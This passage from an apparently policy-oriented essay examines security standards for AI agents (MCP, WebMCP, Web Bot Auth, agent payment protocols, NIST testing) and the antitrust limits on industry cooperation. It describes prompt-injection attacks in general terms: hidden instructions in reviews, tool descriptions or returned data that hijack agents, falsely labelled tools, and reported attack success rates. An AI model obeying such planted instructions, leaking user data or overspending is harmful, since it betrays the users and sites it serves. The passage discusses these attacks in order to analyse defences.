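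MCP has security rules. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026), a Microsoft engineer who helps maintain the protocol describes its July 2026 revision. Software that uses MCP must now check which login service issued a response. This prevents an attack that makes the software send one service credentials meant for another. Companies can also control centrally which MCP servers their employees' agents may use.

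These rules govern who may connect. If an agent has permission to read a company's customer reviews, and one review contains a hidden instruction, the agent will pass every login check and may still follow the instruction. McCaffrey does not mention prompt injection among the changes. The maintainers could make the login check mandatory because it is a simple comparison that either succeeds or fails, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a model will follow a hidden instruction.

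### WebMCP and the dispute at the W3C

WebMCP is a proposal to let web pages offer tools to agents. A shop could register one tool for choosing a shirt's size and another for adding the shirt to the basket. The agent would then call those tools instead of working out which buttons to press. Despite its name, WebMCP doesn't use the MCP protocol, though its tools are structured like MCP's.

The editors of *WebMCP*, a draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, come from Microsoft and Google. By 5 November 2026, Chrome and Edge were running public trials of WebMCP and ChatGPT's desktop app supported it, according to an unofficial guide also titled *WebMCP*. The draft is not yet a W3C standard. Minutes of a 25 June meeting record a decision to ask W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups for reviews (W3C, 2026). The proposal was also moving from the community group to a working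 group, which can produce formal standards.

Apple's Safari team opposed WebMCP that month, according to Grigsby's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (2026). The team wants websites to improve the ordinary labels on buttons and forms, which would also help people who use screen readers. Its statement, reproduced in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, quotes the acknowledgment in the WebMCP draft that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior".

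A site can label a tool as read-only, meaning that it changes nothing, when the tool in fact places an order. P3P had the same weakness because it relied on sites to describe their own privacy practices accurately. Google (2026) advises agent developers to assume that a tool makes changes unless its description or label clearly says otherwise. This is a sensible precaution with honest sites, but it doesn't protect against a site that labels its tools falsely.

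WebMCP's security rules have lagged behind its release. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of slides from November 2025, warned that attackers could hide instructions in a tool's description or in the data it returns. Yet according to Di Maio, the draft's security section was still an empty placeholder in February 2026, when Chrome already had a preview. The draft has since gained labels for read-only tools and untrusted content. In September, *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) found that the draft still did not define how a tool should stop and ask the user for confirmation.

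The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews how proposals would affect the web as a whole, has argued about who should solve this. In discussions recorded in its *Incubation* (2026), Google's Dominic Farolino said agents already mix up data from different sites when they use ordinary forms, so the solution has to come from a different layer of software. TAG member Matthew Atkinson replied that building agents into the web platform before resolving these problems would make matters worse.

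Farolino is right that a web page's list of tools can't stop an agent from copying an email into the wrong site, but no standards body appears to have a specification for the layer that could. The TAG plans a separate document on security, privacy and the delegation of a user's identity in agentic browsing. W3C's *User Agents* (2026) already sets out the principle that a browser serves its user and owes that user certain duties, but testing whether an agent meets those duties will require much more detailed rules.

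On 26 October the TAG published a list of concerns about WebMCP without reaching agreement. One concern was that sites might offer agents functions that people could not use themselves. Google has meanwhile been changing the design to try to win Mozilla's support.

### Proving who an agent is and what it may spend

Web Bot Auth, a standard that an IETF working group has been developing since 2025, would let websites verify which company runs an agent. The company publishes a public key and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key, and websites use the public key to check the signature. The working group does not appear to have published a final version yet.

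The request signing behind Web Bot Auth already works. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents they studied that signed its requests, while six others presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome traffic. Cloudflare, which helped design Web Bot Auth and handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, could enforce it. But signing makes an agent easier to block, as the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity suggests. Signing is also more complicated for agents in a user's own browser, where the user and the agent may take turns clicking on the same page.

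A valid signature shows whose agent is visiting a site, but it doesn't show whether the agent is safe. It could still improve safety indirectly, because a site that traced a series of bad orders to one vendor could complain to that vendor or block it. The Linux Foundation has taken on a related project, the Agent Name Service, which it describes as a source of verifiable identity for agents.

Payment protocols do more to limit the damage. Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, and OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month. Under Google's system, a user can sign a record of what the agent may buy, such as a medium blue shirt for under $40, and the shop and the payment company can check the order against it. OpenAI and Stripe use a payment token that works only at a particular shop and up to a set amount.

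With either system, an attacker who has taken over the agent can't simply spend $400. The attacker could still make the agent leak an email, and a seller could still steer it to a worse shirt for $39.

Payments also come closer to meeting the four conditions than any other part of the agent layer. Banks and shops bear much of the cost of card fraud, so they have a reason to care about unsafe agents even if they have no connection with the makers. A computer can check a signature and a spending limit almost instantly. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can refuse transactions, and they already impose security rules on shops that accept cards. The main obstacle is that Google and OpenAI are promoting different protocols, much as Netscape and Microsoft did with encryption.

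| Agent standard | What it connects | What it does for safety |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agents with tools and data | Controls logins and access |
| WebMCP | Agents with functions on a web page | Adds labels that a site can falsify |
| Web Bot Auth | Agents with websites that want to know who they are | Makes vendors easier to hold responsible |
| Payment protocols | Agents with shops and payment companies | Limit what an agent can spend |

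### NIST and the missing test

NIST can't force a company to adopt a standard for agents, but it could help create the test that the industry lacks. In January 2025, its AI safety institute published an experiment on how easily attackers could hijack an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, while a new attack written for this model succeeded 81% of the time.

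An agent can pass a published test and still be easy to attack. New attacks can make its test result out of date in a week, whereas a better forgery technique doesn't invalidate a certificate's existing log entry. A useful standard would have to specify a process, such as regular attacks by an outside team with a fixed budget, and not just a pass mark on a fixed list of tests.

In February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative does not appear to have produced a finished test for browser agents, but NIST's membership in the Agentic AI Foundation connects this research with the companies that write the protocols.

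### How much of the defences other companies can reuse

Chrome's defences are partly open. Parker says that the origin sets, which limit the sites an agent can use during a task, could become a mechanism that people can audit within the browser. Chromium's public code includes settings and checks for an agent's moves between sites. However, deciding which sites are relevant also requires a model, and Google has not published that model or its instructions. The same is true of the critic, a second model that checks each action the agent proposes.

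Google has described both defences publicly but does not seem to have written a formal specification for either. Another browser maker could copy the idea and reuse some of the code, but it would have to supply its own models. Two browser makers could then both claim to have origin sets while their browsers allow different transfers of data.

Other vendors have opened different parts of their work:

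| Defence or test | What is public | What stays private or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin sets | A description and some of the code that enforces them | The model that judges relevance |
| Chrome's critic | A description | The model, its instructions and its test results |
| Perplexity's BrowseSafe | The detector and its benchmark | Comet's other defences |
| Anthropic's defences for Claude in Chrome | Some attack success rates | The classifiers that look for attacks |
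| SOPGuard, from university researchers | The code and test data | No commercial browser is known to use it |

Publishing a detector such as BrowseSafe lets outsiders test it, but it also lets attackers practise evading it, so a vendor can have a legitimate reason to keep its detector private. That reason is weaker for a benchmark, and weaker still for a rule such as never showing a password to the model, which should work even if attackers know about it.

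Anthropic has used its test results as a selling point. In August 2025 it reported that its defences had cut the success rate of attacks on Claude in Chrome from 23.6% to 11.2%, and that November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model on a different test. Publishing these figures puts some pressure on competitors to do the same. But each vendor can choose the test that suits it, so the results are not a common standard.

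Companies share some testing tools. In its June 2026 advice, Google points developers to Petri and Bloom, two tools that Anthropic has released as open source. Google also recommends the main defences that Chrome uses. It further suggests encoding untrusted text before the model sees it, which makes the text about a third longer but prevents an attacker from faking the marks that show where the text ends.

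### Which agent practices are likely to spread

Hidden instructions at least partly meet the first condition for a shared standard, because a hijacked agent can expose the data of customers or colleague who never used it. Company administrators, large websites and browser extension stores, among others, could refuse unsafe agents, but they lack a cheap and reliable test. Until someone else measures attack success rates, vendors will therefore probably keep advertising their own figures.

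Rules about which data an agent may move between sites are more likely to become shared standards. A tester can plant a secret on one page and check whether it turns up on another, as Wang and colleagues did. The browser can enforce such a rule in ordinary code, even if it needs a model for the difficult cases.

Advertising revenue could discourage Google from adopting one version. In an illustration in Parker's post, the agent does not see banner adverts because they come from sites unrelated to the task. If agents did much of people's shopping, this would reduce the value of the adverts Google sells. Parker says Google left the full system out of the first release because it wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks. There is no evidence that advertising influenced the decision.

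The conflict is clearer for protection against sponsored listings that steer an agent to worse products, because an agent that ignores paid placement threatens the income of any company that sells ad placement. This protection will probably remain a selling point for companies without a large advertising business, as tracking protection has.

### When the dominant firm writes the rules

The best argument for letting Google lead is that it can establish a standard quickly. Certificate Transparency protected people who had never used Chrome because Google could make its rule unavoidable. A smaller browser that had rejected unlogged certificates in 2018 would mostly have seemed broken to its own users.

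Google's reach has also given WebMCP an early start. In the review by the W3C TAG, Farolino reported that websites in Chrome's trial had registered tools about 172 million times. A page can register its tools each time it loads, so this is not a count of websites, but it shows more use than most draft standards get. One company that tested WebMCP found that agents without it used roughly five to ten times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The company has built a business around agents, so a neutral test would be more convincing.

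A leader can also write rules that suit its own products. The TAG's Marcos Cáceres warned that developers would tailor the wording of their WebMCP tools to the models they targeted. If most developers tested only with Gemini, other agents could perform worse on the same sites, even though the standard treated every agent equally. His opinion is not neutral, because he also contributed to the Safari team's objection, but websites that worked properly only in Internet Explorer caused a similar problem 20 years ago.

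Standards bodies can correct some of this. Google has proposed a Prompt API, which would let web pages use an AI model supplied by the browser. Mozilla objected to attaching a model's terms and conditions to a web feature. At a W3C (2026) meeting on 11 June, the group agreed that browsers should have to use a permissively licensed model but did not decide exactly what would qualify. Mozilla helped to change the proposal despite having less than 3% of the market.

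Chrome's extension store gives Google more direct power. Google says it may change the store's policies to reflect what it learns about agents. If it required every agent to limit itself to relevant sites, Google would become the enforcer that a safety standard needs. But the rule would apply to Claude in Chrome and the ChatGPT extension and not to Google's own Gemini, which doesn't pass through the store.

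Certificate Transparency suggests a fair way for Google to set requirements for agents. Google had to log its own certificates too, and anyone could inspect the logs. If Google published its requirements, let an outside tester apply them to Gemini, and accepted the same consequences for failure as its competitors, they would have much less reason to suspect that the requirements were a pretext.

### What antitrust law allows competitors to agree on

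American antitrust law does not prohibit competitors from working together on safety. Courts usually judge joint technical standards under the rule of reason, the balancing test the appeals court chose for Microsoft's bundle. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause an antitrust problem if properly designed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore exchange examples of hidden instructions, or build a common test, at fairly low legal risk. They should keep prices and launch plans out of those discussions.

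Companies that use a standard to exclude a rival can face antitrust claims. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube, one of the pipe makers, immunity from antitrust law. If several browser makers designed a security test around features that only their own agents had, they could face a similar claim.

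Companies also can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. An agreement among AI companies to delay releasing their agents for six months would therefore carry far more legal risk than an agreement on how to test them, even though models of racing suggest that a joint delay could sometimes make everyone safer.

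European law makes a similar distinction. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. The carmakers were allowed to cooperate on the technology, but not to agree to limit how well it worked. Browser makers could likewise agree on a minimum level of protection for agents, but not agree to offer only that minimum.

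The Commission's guidelines favour standards that anyone can help to write and that nobody has to adopt. The CA/Browser Forum has found a way to combine voluntary standards with the enforcement they need. Its members write the rules together, and each browser maker then decides for itself which certificates to reject. Agent makers could do the same by developing a common test in a body such as the Agentic AI Foundation and letting each browser, shop and card network decide how to respond to the results.
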